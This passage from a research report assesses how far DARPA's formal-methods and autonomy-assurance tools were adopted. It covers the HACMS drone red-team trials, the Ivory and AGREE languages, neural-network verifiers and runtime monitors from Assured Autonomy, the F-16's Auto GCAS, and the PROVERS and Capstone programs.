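The 2017 helicopter flight was closer to a demonstration of prepared attacks than to an open-ended search for weaknesses. In one attack, a virus from the USB device tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In the other, malicious camera software tried to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot on board, while DARPA counts two test pilots.

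The red team concluded in its final report that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack." It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the verified components. Hackers who tried the quadcopter at DEF CON in 2021 had no more success. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes an attack on a quadcopter with conventional software. The attackers got in through its camera, overwrote the keys that protected its radio link and flew it back to their own base.

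### Architecture and proof changed together

These trials are strong evidence that the whole redesign worked, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from formal methods. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, so ordinary encryption and authentication would have stopped one of the first attacks without any formal proof. Separating the camera from the flight controls is also a familiar engineering measure.

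Some important code on the final helicopter had no proof. Its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because the hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from the outside world. The network software was ordinary C, and the designers relied on encryption to limit what an attacker who controlled it could do. But this architecture depends on the kernel to keep its parts separate, and a flaw in an unverified kernel might have let the red team out of the camera partition. To measure what the proofs added, DARPA would have needed to test another version of the helicopter with the same partitions on an unverified kernel. The managers and engineers describe no such test.

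There is also no measured comparison of costs. Klein and colleagues write that engineers can now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing, but nobody secured a second helicopter by conventional means for comparison. The Air Team's $18 million also paid for inventing the tools, so it does not show the price of a retrofit.

The trials also had limits. They excluded stolen operator credentials, radio jamming and hardware flaws. The red team examined only the rebuilt portions of the software, and it told the developers about any problems so they could fix them before the next round. Six weeks with the full source code is a serious test, but a foreign intelligence service could spend years looking for flaws.

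### Ivory and Tower

Galois had 18 months to produce a secure autopilot for the quadcopter and began by designing a programming language. *Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs*, a 2014 report on the work by Hickey, Pike and colleagues, admits that this sounds "audacious if not ludicrous." The team saved time by building the language, Ivory, inside an existing one, Haskell. An Ivory program is a Haskell program that generates C code when it runs, and Haskell's checks reject many mistakes before any C is generated.

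Astrée analyzes existing C code to check whether it can write outside a ten-element array. In Ivory, the programmer must use an index whose type allows only the values 0 to 9, so a program that could write elsewhere does not compile. Ivory also forbids null pointers and prevents programs from requesting extra memory while they run.

Ivory guaranteed this for individual functions, but the engineers still had to write C by hand to connect them. This code was "ruining both our productivity and our assurance story," so they built Tower on top of Ivory. In Tower, an engineer lists the tasks in a system and the channels between them. To blink a light, for example, one task determines every tenth of a second whether the light should be on and sends the result through a channel to a second task, which turns the light on or off. Tower generates the C code that schedules both tasks and passes the messages.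 It can do this for more than one operating system and also produces a model of the architecture for other tools to check.

The two languages took about 14 engineer-months to build, and the autopilot took another 22. The engineers wrote about 13,000 lines for the autopilot and its circuit board, and a program generated 10,000 more for packing and unpacking radio messages. Together these produced 48,000 lines of C. Excluding the time spent on the languages, the engineers wrote about 28 lines per working day, compared with three for the seL4 proof. But seL4's proof covers everything the kernel does, while Ivory's checks mainly rule out memory errors and do not show that an autopilot steers correctly.

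Hickey and colleagues call the gain in productivity "dramatic." They compare their autopilot with two open-source ones, ArduPilot and PX4, which had similar amounts of code but more autonomous features. They do not report how long either took to build, so the size of the gain is unknown. Their autopilot also relied on a 10,000-line C++ library from ArduPilot. It contained about 2,500 automatic checks for problems such as arithmetic overflow, and they had hoped to prove that these checks would never fail, but the model checker CBMC could not handle the whole program.

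Outsiders would have found Ivory hard to use. A full build took more than seven minutes. Error messages described Haskell's internal types instead of the mistake in the Ivory program, and a forgotten definition might not cause an error until the end of the build. Galois's engineers could tolerate these problems because they controlled the compiler. When a kind of bug kept appearing, they changed the language to prevent it. An aircraft maker that adopted Ivory would have needed its own Haskell experts or continuing help from Galois.

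Ivory did spread further within HACMS, and by the end all the quadcopter's flight-control functions and some critical functions on the helicopter were written in it. But Galois' *ivory*, the language's page in the public library of Haskell packages, lists the last release as April 5, 2019, two years after the program finished. In August 2026 the page showed 24 downloads over the previous 30 days, and a copy from December 2025 showed 22. Automated systems may account for some of these.

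Ivory is still used by ReactHome, a home and industrial automation project, to write software for dimmers, sensors and lighting controllers. The project has recorded more than 3,000 code changes, which suggests sustained work. Its documentation also proposes uses in power grids but names no installations. DistRap, a volunteer group, maintained its own version of Tower, with a copyright notice that runs to 2022. Ivory reaches step 4 on the scale through ReactHome, and probably step 6, since the project seems to have no connection with DARPA. But neither project resembles the work on military aircraft for which DARPA paid Galois to develop the languages.

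No study has tested why Ivory declined, but the other cases suggest some reasons. Amazon could apply SAW to its existing code, whereas a company that wanted Ivory's guarantees had to rewrite its software in an unfamiliar language. CompCert had AbsInt to sell and support it, while Ivory's package page still lists two Galois engineers as its maintainers. Competition from Rust, another language that prevents memory errors, probably mattered too. Hickey and colleagues considered Rust but preferred Haskell's convenience for generating repetitive code. Rust had no stable release in 2014, but it later gained a large community and support from major technology companies, so programmers could get much of Ivory's protection without learning Haskell.

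### The architecture tools, eChronos and Tangram Flex

Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built two tools, AGREE and Resolute, to check a system's design. Both work on models in AADL, a standard language for describing how a system's hardware and software fit together. Engineers can use them without writing their programs in a new language, although someone has to build the model.

AGREE checks whether components that behave correctly individually also behave correctly together. Engineers give each component a contract that states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. On the helicopter, Boeing had to control which ground stations could issue which commands. One station might have permission to point the camera but not to change the course. Engineers used AGREE to try to prove, from the contracts alone, that the helicopter would never act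 on a command from a station not authorized to give it. When AGREE cannot find a proof, it can produce a sequence of events that breaks the rule. Engineers must still show, by testing or other means, that each component's code fulfills its contract.

Resolute organizes the argument that a system is secure. For example, the claim that the vehicle executes only unmodified commands from the ground station depends on sound encryption and on every command passing through the decryption component before anything acts on it. Resolute checks the second condition by tracing the paths messages can take through the model. If an engineer later adds a path that bypasses decryption, Resolute can no longer support the claim, whereas a written security argument would simply become out of date.

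AGREE and Resolute had a better start than Ivory because one of their developers, Rockwell Collins (now Collins Aerospace), also builds avionics and could use them itself. The company took both tools into DARPA's later Cyber Assured Systems Engineering program (CASE), which kept them in development, but again with DARPA's money. *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), an article for the US Army, lists the CASE tools among those the Army could use but names no Army project that has adopted them. There is therefore clear evidence for step 3 for AGREE and Resolute, but it is unknown whether engineers now use them on products without research funding.

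The seL4 group also wrote eChronos, a small operating system for microcontrollers that lack the memory protection seL4 needs. eChronos flew on the quadcopter in January 2014, and the group proved some properties of the code the following month. The code became open source in August 2015. The helicopter would have given eChronos a more realistic trial, but Boeing's flight computer needed VxWorks. Trustworthy Systems reports that the group then moved on to CASE. Its account of HACMS mentions no other vehicle that used eChronos.

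Some of the program's influence may have spread through people and companies instead of the original tools. Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA "Game Changer" Award* calls HACMS a catalyst for two of the company's spin-offs, Tangram Flex and ExistX. Galois does not say which HACMS tools, if any, the spin-offs sell. The spin-offs are evidence that the program helped create businesses, but not that anyone adopted Ivory or the other tools.

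### Two accounts of transition

DARPA says that the HACMS tools "have transitioned to parts of the U.S. government, and defense and commercial industries." It also reports successful applications to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Neither the case study nor the agency's web page on cyber resiliency names any current users.

In the last phase, researchers studied how HACMS technology could help other military systems, including ground robots, ship controls, networked weapons and satellites. These studies fell short of adoption. Fisher and colleagues say that every study produced a report, but only some included a working proof of concept, usually for part of the system.

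Mills, Kapadia and Price gave a much less favorable account in September 2025. They praise HACMS and several later collaborations between DARPA and the Army, but describe the successes as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services." Mills and Kapadia are Army officers and Price is a retired one, but all three worked at DARPA or supported its director's office. They wanted the Army to use more of DARPA's tools, which gave them a reason to emphasize how little the Army had done. They had no obvious reason to understate DARPA's record, so their admission is more credible than the same complaint from a rival agency.

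The two accounts can both be true, because DARPA can count a transition even if no service uses the tool routinely. seL4, the main exception among the program's technologies, had advantages the others lacked. Its correctness proof was finished three years before HACMS began, and its later users included companies outside the program.

HACMS also did not create a requirement to buy verified software. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military agencies would start asking for proofs in their contracts, and that companies would then acquire the skills to produce them and reuse those skills in civilian products such as pacemakers. The Pentagon had tried something similar with the Orange Book in the 1980s, with little success. According to Fisher, Congress told the Pentagon after HACMS to study the program's methods, but this did not oblige contractors to use them.

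Even supporters in the Army disagreed with part of the HACMS approach. The program's most striking achievement was a retrofit, but Mills and colleagues quote Major General Jake Kwon, a senior officer at Army headquarters, who wanted formal methods in the requirements for new weapons because "we can ill afford to retrofit our weapons systems after they're fielded." By 2025 DARPA and the services were planning larger "capstone" projects to move the tools beyond single vehicles.

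## Autonomy assurance: DARPA's toolchains and the F-16's collision avoidance

People could read the software on the HACMS vehicles and, with enough effort, prove it correct. A neural network that steers by camera depends on thousands or millions of numbers set by training. Nobody can check those numbers line by line against a specification, and nobody can verify a human pilot either. Two publicly funded projects tried to make vehicles safe under such controllers. DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in 2017 to build tools for vehicles with learned components. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which dates from the 1980s, takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. It flies on much of the US fighter fleet and has saved more than a dozen pilots. Assured Autonomy left a collection of public research tools, but there is far less evidence that working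 engineers use them.

### What DARPA asked for

*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a DARPA briefing for prospective contractors, illustrated the problem with a car's brakes. If electronics merely pass on the driver's command, engineers can produce evidence that the brakes are safe. They cannot do so if the car brakes by itself and relies on a neural network to spot obstacles. Testing alone would not be enough. The briefing cited a RAND Corporation estimate that it would require 11 billion miles of driving, which would take 500 years and cost $6 billion.

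DARPA's answer was "continual assurance." *Assured Autonomy*, the program's web page, defines this as evidence that is provisional at design time and that operators keep checking and updating while the vehicle runs. The plan had three phases between May 2018 and April 2022 and divided the research into verification, monitoring and assurance cases. Other contractors supplied vehicles for testing the results.

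Verification at design time consists of proofs and simulations of the learned component and of the vehicle around it. The evidence holds only while the vehicle meets the conditions the engineers assumed.

Monitors check those conditions in operation. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describes one that a team at Vanderbilt University built for camera images. A second neural network learns to compress the training images and reconstruct them. It reconstructs strange scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so the size of its error shows how unusual an image is. The monitor compares each new error with the errors on a set of ordinary images. If only 10 of 1,000 ordinary images have an error at least as large, the new image scores 0.01. About one ordinary image in a hundred would score that low, so the monitor raises an alarm only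 when low scores accumulate.

The team tried this in a driving simulator. A car traveling at 90 to 100 kilometers per hour had to stop for an obstacle about 100 meters ahead, and its networks had trained only on dry or slightly rainy scenes. The monitor detected heavier rain with a short delay and few false alarms. However, the researchers had chosen the change to heavy rain in advance, and the simulated rain affected only how the scene looked, not the car's grip on the road.

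An assurance case is a structured argument that links evidence to a safety claim. For an underwater vehicle, the top claim might be that it will not hit an obstacle. Narrower claims support it, for example that the network recognizes obstacles early enough and that the vehicle can turn in time. Each of these rests on test results or proofs. Resolute, from HACMS, already checked such arguments against a system's design. DARPA now wanted software to re-evaluate the argument during operation, so that an alarm about unfamiliar images would immediately weaken every claim that depends on recognition.

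The briefing included illustrative targets. By the last phase, monitors were to add no more than 10% to the computing load, and tools were to cut the number of physical trials by a factor of 1,000, so a system that had needed 10,000 to 100,000 trials would need 10 to 100.

### A verification query worked by hand

Suppose a tiny network helps steer an aircraft back to the middle of a runway. Its input, x, is the aircraft's distance from the centerline in meters, from −2 on the left to 2 on the right. The network has two units. Each outputs zero or a simple function of x, whichever is larger:

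a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x)

The network then sets the size of the steering correction, in degrees, to y = 3a + 3b. An engineer wants to know whether y can exceed 8.

Interval analysis, the simplest method that Astrée uses, finds that a lies between 0 and 2 and that b does too. The largest possible y would then be 12, so the analysis cannot rule out a violation. This is a false alarm. The two units are never both above zero, and the intervals do not record that. A verifier can remove the alarm by treating the two sides of the runway separately:

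| Case | a | b | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 2 | x | 0 | 3x | 6 |
| x from −2 to 0 | 0 | −x | −3x | 6 |

The correction therefore never exceeds 6 degrees. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 5, the verifier would have returned a counterexample such as x = 2.

Case splitting takes rapidly more computation as a network grows. Each unit may be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Marabou, a verifier from Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, delays each split until it is necessary and uses algebra to discard whole groups of cases. Vanderbilt's verifier, NNV, calculates, layer by layer, the set of outputs that the permitted inputs can produce. It describes these sets with shapes called stars, which fit more tightly than intervals and so cause fewer false alarms.

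Karsai and colleagues report a much larger query on VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers and 138 million parameters. They asked whether VGG16 would classify a picture the same way if someone added a particular pattern of noise, scaled by at most 0.00000002. NNV took 574 seconds on one processor core to prove that it would. NNV found counterexamples for the slightly larger VGG19.

Ten minutes is impressive for a network of that size, but the check covered only one picture and tiny amounts of one kind of noise. A passing cloud changes an image far more than that. NNV also proved that an underwater vehicle would avoid an obstacle over a single step of its motion. That result is closer to what a buyer would want to know, but it covers far less than a whole mission.

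### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

One of the program's main test cases was an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to follow the centerline of a runway or taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), TaxiNet takes a camera image as input and returns the aircraft's distance from the centerline in meters and the angle between its heading and the centerline. An ordinary controller uses these values to steer.

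The requirement for the whole aircraft is easy to write down. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) counts a taxi run as a failure if the aircraft strays 2 meters or more to either side. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) adds that the aircraft must stay aligned without a pilot's help at night, in rain and in crosswinds. A requirement for the network is much harder to write. TaxiNet should report the right distance for every picture of a runway, but nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels are pictures of a runway.

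Researchers at two University of California campuses, working with two Boeing engineers, avoided this difficulty by testing the whole system in a flight simulator, which required no definition of a runway picture. They wrote the test conditions in Scenic, a language that lets an engineer vary details such as the time of day or the starting position within limits instead of specifying each scene. A companion toolkit, VerifAI, draws scenes from the description and searches for ones in which the aircraft fails. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) report in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* that the search found conditions that made the aircraft deviate significantly from the line and sometimes leave the runway. They used these failures to debug the system and retrain the network. Such a search can't prove that no failures remain, but it gave Boeing's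 engineers specific faults to work on.

A second team, which included Collins Aerospace and the University of Minnesota, tried to keep the aircraft safe even when the network was wrong. The two had built AGREE and Resolute in HACMS. The team placed a monitor over the Boeing system and gave the network a simulated defect. Collins's project page has videos of the monitor intervening to keep the aircraft safe, but it doesn't give the number of trials, and the engineers had chosen the defect themselves. Darren Cofer of Collins and colleagues, including Boeing engineers, later flight-tested a neural network for collision avoidance with the same kind of protection. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites their paper on the test.

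### What became of the tools

DARPA had promised publicly available tools for commercial and defense engineers, and the program published them. The agency's page links to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *Continual Assurance of Learning-Enabled, Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), which offers worked examples, documentation and video demonstrations. Registered users can run tools in a web browser, so they avoid the installation problems that have stopped users of other academic verifiers.

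Neither the portal's introduction nor DARPA's page names an organization outside the program that relies on the tools. Nor does DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary by the Pentagon's office for operational testing that appeared just after the program's planned end. None of the three reports whether the teams met the targets for monitoring overhead or physical trials.

The tools themselves have fared differently:

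| Tool | Purpose | Public evidence | Step supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALC toolchain (Vanderbilt) | Train, verify and monitor learned components in one environment | Work on an underwater vehicle within the program | 3 |
| NNV (Vanderbilt) | Prove properties of neural networks | Used on the same vehicle; version 2.0 described in 2023 | 3 |
| Scenic (Berkeley) | Describe test scenes | Used on Boeing's taxiing system; version 3.0 described in 2023 | 3 |
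| Marabou (Stanford and Hebrew University) | Prove properties of neural networks | Version 2.0 described in 2024 | 2 |
| CSAF (Galois) | Simulate and test controllers | One packaged version, no recent changes | 2 |

These placements are minimums. NNV, Scenic and Marabou all had major new versions after the program's planned end, so they have not disappeared. Researchers elsewhere can build on such tools without buying a vehicle, which probably helps keep them in development. The program's public record does not establish that a manufacturer uses any of the five in its regular work, which would be a different achievement. Boeing's work with Scenic does not count as adoption because Boeing's taxiing system was one of the program's own test platforms.

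CSAF, the Control Systems Analysis Framework, shows the clearest decline and seems close to disappearing. The software index entry Galois' *csaf-controls* records 376 code changes by seven contributors, the last more than three years before the index's check. The package has had one version and was downloaded seven times in a month. Nobody had reported a problem or proposed a change in the year before the check. Downloads understate use somewhat, since people can also copy the code directly, but a project with active users normally gets occasional problem reports.

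One of CSAF's built-in examples simulates an F-16 with an autopilot that avoids the ground. The real aircraft already had one.

### How the F-16 system decides when to act

Auto GCAS relies on run-time assurance, which pairs a controller that nobody can fully check with a simple monitor and a backup maneuver that engineers can check. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a car heading for a wall. At 100 miles an hour and two feet from the wall, the car has not crashed yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor must therefore trigger the backup, in this case full braking, while the car still has room to stop.

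A car traveling at *v* meters per second that can brake at *a* meters per second squared needs *v*²/(2*a*) meters to stop. At 20 meters per second, with braking of 8 meters per second squared, that is 25 meters. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers another 2 meters between checks, so the monitor should leave control to the driver until the gap falls below 27 meters, then brake.

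The calculation is the same whether a person or a neural network is driving, so engineers need not verify the monitor again when someone retrains the network. It does require an accurate model of the car, and the 25 meters would be wrong on ice. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

In the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot is the controller that cannot be verified. The system predicts the jet's path from its position and performance and compares it with a digital terrain map. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

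Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* sets out the designers' three requirements for Auto GCAS. In order of priority, the system must do no harm, must not interfere with the pilot, and must prevent collisions. This order makes sense because fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground and in tight formation, where an unnecessary pull-up could ruin an attack or endanger another jet. Airbus's engineers could investigate Astrée's false alarms at their desks, but a pilot has no time to do so, and one who expected false alarms would have good reason to switch the system off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment to act.

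During a training flight over Arizona in May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS, the jet's automatic collision avoidance system, did not take over until about the third call. It leveled the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

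Some engineers consider such sudden takeovers too crude for vehicles that must operate near their limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a gentler alternative in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, which blends the pilot's command with the backup maneuver. A number between 0 and 1 sets the mixture, staying at 0 when the aircraft is well within its limits and rising as it approaches a limit. They flew the system on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break altitude, boundary and g-force limits, and the system enforced them every time. The design can also supervise an AI pilot, although a human was flying in these tests. Auto GCAS has a much longer record in ordinary service.

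### From a cancelled project to the fleet

Five researchers at what is now the Air Force Research Laboratory conceived Auto GCAS in the 1980s. After years of testing and improvements in digital maps, it worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the program because of an analysis of accident data. By the standards of the other cases, Auto GCAS then looked like a failed research project, even though its demonstration had succeeded.

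The kind of crash the system was meant to prevent kept happening. One in 2001 killed Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and the photographer Judson Brohmer. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Keithley, who later commanded George's squadron, said in an account from Air Force Reserve Command that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the program and found that the earlier analysis listed accidents without the hours flown, so nobody could calculate accident rates. Mapes obtained the hours and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure. According to Airman Magazine, he calculated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft, and this case persuaded officials to approve its installation. The article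 relies heavily on Mapes's own account, which may overstate one person's part in a decision that many officials had to make.

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flight tests of the modern version began in 2009 at NASA's center in the California desert. By the fall of 2010 the developers had completed 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The first F-16s received the system four years later. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it first saved a pilot during a steep strafing attack, when the jet recovered just over 500 feet above the ground. Less than two months later it saved another pilot, who wrote to thank the laboratory. That pilot had known the victims of the two most recent F-16 crashes and thought installing the system earlier might have prevented both.

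The F-35 was due to get Auto GCAS around 2026, but the laboratory, Lockheed Martin and others brought this forward, according to the defense publisher Mönch. Installation began in 2019. By 2022 all active F-22s had a version of the system, as did nearly all the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. Maintaining the system is now routine, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) includes a photograph of a technician repairing components in New Mexico that March.

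The Air Force paid for the research, owns the jets and employs the pilots, so purchases by others are better evidence that the system is worth its price. The US Navy's Super Hornets warn the pilot about terrain but do not pull up automatically, and the Navy did not ask industry about adding that ability until November 2025. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) quotes a Navy budget document's claim that Auto GCAS "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps" over two decades. The House of Representatives had also pressed the Navy for a plan. Aviation Week, a trade magazine, has since reported that installation will begin.

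On December 2, 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defense ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that takes over an F-16 when a crash is imminent, even if the pilot is unconscious. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) names Lockheed Martin as the supplier.

### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, the highest published count for that aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither total is dated, and the lower one is probably just older. The Air Force had already counted 12 F-16s saved by 2022, along with three F-22s.

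The number of F-22 saves is in dispute. In 2022 the Air Force Safety Center counted three, while Lockheed Martin accepted only one, in Alaska in 2020. In a 2016 incident over the Gulf of Mexico, the software only sounded a warning, and the disoriented pilot pulled up without further help. Unlike the F-16's version, the F-22's enforces a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, so a pull-up does not prove that the jet would have hit anything. Adding the F-22 saves to Lockheed Martin's F-16 count gives 14 to 16 pilots saved, depending on which F-22 count is used. There may have been more since.

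Counting a save requires estimating what would have happened without the system. That estimate is very strong for an unconscious student in a steep dive and weaker for a pilot who responded to a warning. Comparing crash rates in jets with and without the system would be more rigorous, but neither the Air Force's published totals nor Lockheed Martin's include such a comparison. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes is also an estimate, and it comes from a developer of the system. Still, the record compares well with the Air Force's prediction, made around 2016, that the system would save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service. The counts so far are 12 aircraft and more than 10 F-16 pilots.

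### How fair the comparison is

Auto GCAS enforces one requirement in flight and gives engineers no evidence about any other system, so it is not an assurance tool in the usual sense. Pilots need little training to benefit from it, and an air force can pay a contractor to install it. An engineer using NNV needs a trained network, a requirement in mathematical form and enough expertise to interpret a failed proof. A research toolkit would therefore have fewer users even if it were equally good.

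Assured Autonomy also took on a harder problem than Auto GCAS did. Auto GCAS can calculate its distance from the ground using a satellite position and a map, because the terrain does not move. A car cannot use a map to locate pedestrians, and if its neural network is the only part that can detect them, a monitor cannot detect that the network has missed one. The Vanderbilt monitor can report only that an image looks unfamiliar, but a network can also fail on familiar images. Monitors on deployed language models face a similar difficulty, since harmful text is harder to define than a collision.

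The comparison also favors Auto GCAS because it is the older project. It took nearly three decades to reach the fleet, and an audit in the late 1990s would have listed it among the failures. Only about eight years have passed since Assured Autonomy's contractors were due to start. Auto GCAS is also included here because it succeeded, and other flight-safety projects of the 1980s may have had equally good tests and disappeared.

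Two closer comparisons avoid some of these problems. Vanderbilt's researchers used the same logic as Auto GCAS on a model race car. A neural network steered by camera, while a monitor predicted where the car could go and switched to a slower, simpler controller if the car might hit something. The car crashed only without the monitor, and the extra computation took about 7 to 20 milliseconds on average. This worked with learned perception because the monitor checked the car's motion and did not have to analyze the network. But the university had no fleet of vehicles to protect, and nobody was losing expensive cars that the monitor could have saved.

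The other comparison is with Auto GCAS's successor, for which the same laboratory and company developed a system that prevents collisions between aircraft and combined it with Auto GCAS. Lockheed Martin lists industry awards for the work in 2016 and 2019 and projects that it will save 25 pilots and $2.3 billion over 15 years. The developers had a proven product, a satisfied customer and a clear requirement. Yet the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, written when Auto GCAS had saved 11 pilots, says in its headline that the combined system "remains near transition." Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, a short notice from the same laboratory, still does not name any aircraft that carries it. Collisions with the ground caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, so the successor had fewer deaths left to prevent.

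## DARPA's campaign for adoption since 2023: PROVERS and the Capstone

DARPA usually pays to invent and demonstrate a tool and leaves its adoption to others. Since 2023 it has also paid for adoption. Its PROVERS program develops formal-methods tools for engineers who are not specialists. The Resilient Software Systems Capstone applies existing tools to military systems already in service, and an industry accelerator offers seed money to contractors willing to try them. Over the same period, AI agents have made proofs far less work to write, which changes the problem that all three efforts were meant to solve.

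### Tools for engineers who are not specialists

DARPA concedes, in the same document that presents HACMS as its showcase, that formal-methods tools can require a lot of expertise, take a long time to learn and lack polish. Its proposed remedy is PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems). According to DARPA's *PROVERS*, the program lasts 42 months and aims its tools at traditional software developers and systems engineers. A red team attacks the results, and a separate federally funded research center measures them. HACMS also had a red team, but most of the published claims about its costs came from the people who ran the program.

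PROVERS also funds research on proof repair. A proof written by hand often follows the structure of the code. If a programmer splits one function into two, the software may behave the same, but someone has to rewrite the proof steps that mention the old function. An earlier DARPA project, PEARLS, had explored machine learning for this work. PROVERS also includes Proofcraft's effort to make the seL4 proofs hold on more computer boards with less help from experts.

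Collins Aerospace leads one of the teams. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) lists adoption in defense companies' development processes among the program's objectives, so a good demonstration alone would not meet them. In an abstract for a July 2026 workshop, Cofer wrote that big technology companies were using formal methods at scale but that "barriers remain" for defense and aerospace companies (CAV, *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)*, 2026).

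### The Reaper and the accelerator

DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months each, funded jointly with the military services, on equipment in operational use. The teams are to record how much more resilient the software becomes and how much money, time and expertise the tools require. DARPA plans to put the lessons into a Best Practices Guide for other programs.

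The Air Force was the first service to choose a system. It picked the MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone built by General Atomics. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) explains that the Reaper had lower technical barriers than other candidates and its organization had lower cultural ones. Testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. DARPA expects its tools to move some of that checking into development and to produce evidence for security and airworthiness approvals. Like Airbus, the Air Force could therefore spend less on testing it already does, if the officials who grant approvals accept the new evidence in place of some tests.

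An easy case makes sense for a first project, but a program office with messier code or more reluctant engineers should expect to pay more than the Reaper project does.

The Air Force was already retrofitting the drone in June 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025). DARPA had posted no results by late 2026, but a 24-month project that began around June 2025 would not end until mid-2027. DARPA was also working on projects with the Navy, the Army and NASA.

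Meanwhile, the Reaper's expected service life has shortened. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the United States had lost 45 Reapers, about a quarter of the fleet, in its war with Iran by August 13, and that the Air Force wants a cheaper successor sooner. If the tools save money on each later upgrade, replacing the Reaper sooner would reduce the total savings because there would be fewer upgrades. The successor could use the tools from the start, but the priorities officials described to reporters were price, range, payload and a government-owned architecture.

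Kathleen Fisher, who had helped manage HACMS and now directed DARPA's information office, announced the accelerator in June 2025 to more than 300 people at a meeting near Washington. She called the tools "tried-and-true technology that is ready for widespread adoption" (Daigle, 2025, *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*). Each accelerator project is to last 18 months, and a red team will attack the system before and after the contractor applies the tools. These tests will show whether the system improved, but, as with HACMS, it will be harder to tell how much of the improvement came from proof and how much from other changes made during the project.

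Speakers at the meeting also discussed how to promote formal methods. *Formal Methods in Practice*, an account by AdaCore, which sells verification tools, reports advice to avoid treating "formal methods" as a brand and to tell program managers about "software acceleration tools" instead. DARPA's announcement of the Reaper project uses the phrase "software acceleration tools" too. Cost was among the barriers that speakers mentioned most often.

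As long as DARPA is paying, use under either scheme reaches only step 3 on the scale of outcomes. A service's own contribution is somewhat better evidence of demand, but the main test will be whether General Atomics keeps the tools in its development process after the joint funding ends.

### The BAE Systems trial

BAE Systems, a defense company with a PROVERS contract, has published a detailed account of working engineers using formal methods tools. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes work with engineers who maintain safety-critical C++ software. The engineers were experienced programmers without training in formal methods, and they already ran unit tests and commercial code scanners on every change.

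The researchers first had trouble finding suitable tools. They searched Google for "formal methods tool c++" and "static analysis tools c++." They also tried the academic literature but left it out of their survey because few papers linked to a tool and many of the links no longer worked. Model checkers were of little use because the system lacked complete design models, and the team found no tool that could generate them from C++. The engineers had also made clear that they had little interest in learning a new specification or annotation language, which ruled out PVS and ACL2, two tools that have survived from the Orange Book era. The survey ended with 13 open-source tools, one of which was last updated in 2017.

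The researchers still tried two annotation tools to see how much work they would be. In one test, Frama-Clang, which proves properties of C++ code, needed seven lines of annotation to verify a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9. The engineer had to state which memory the loop changes, which facts hold on every pass, and which quantity shows that the loop will end. Astrée infers facts of this kind automatically. The seven lines were enough to prove only that the sum, which is 45, was greater than zero.

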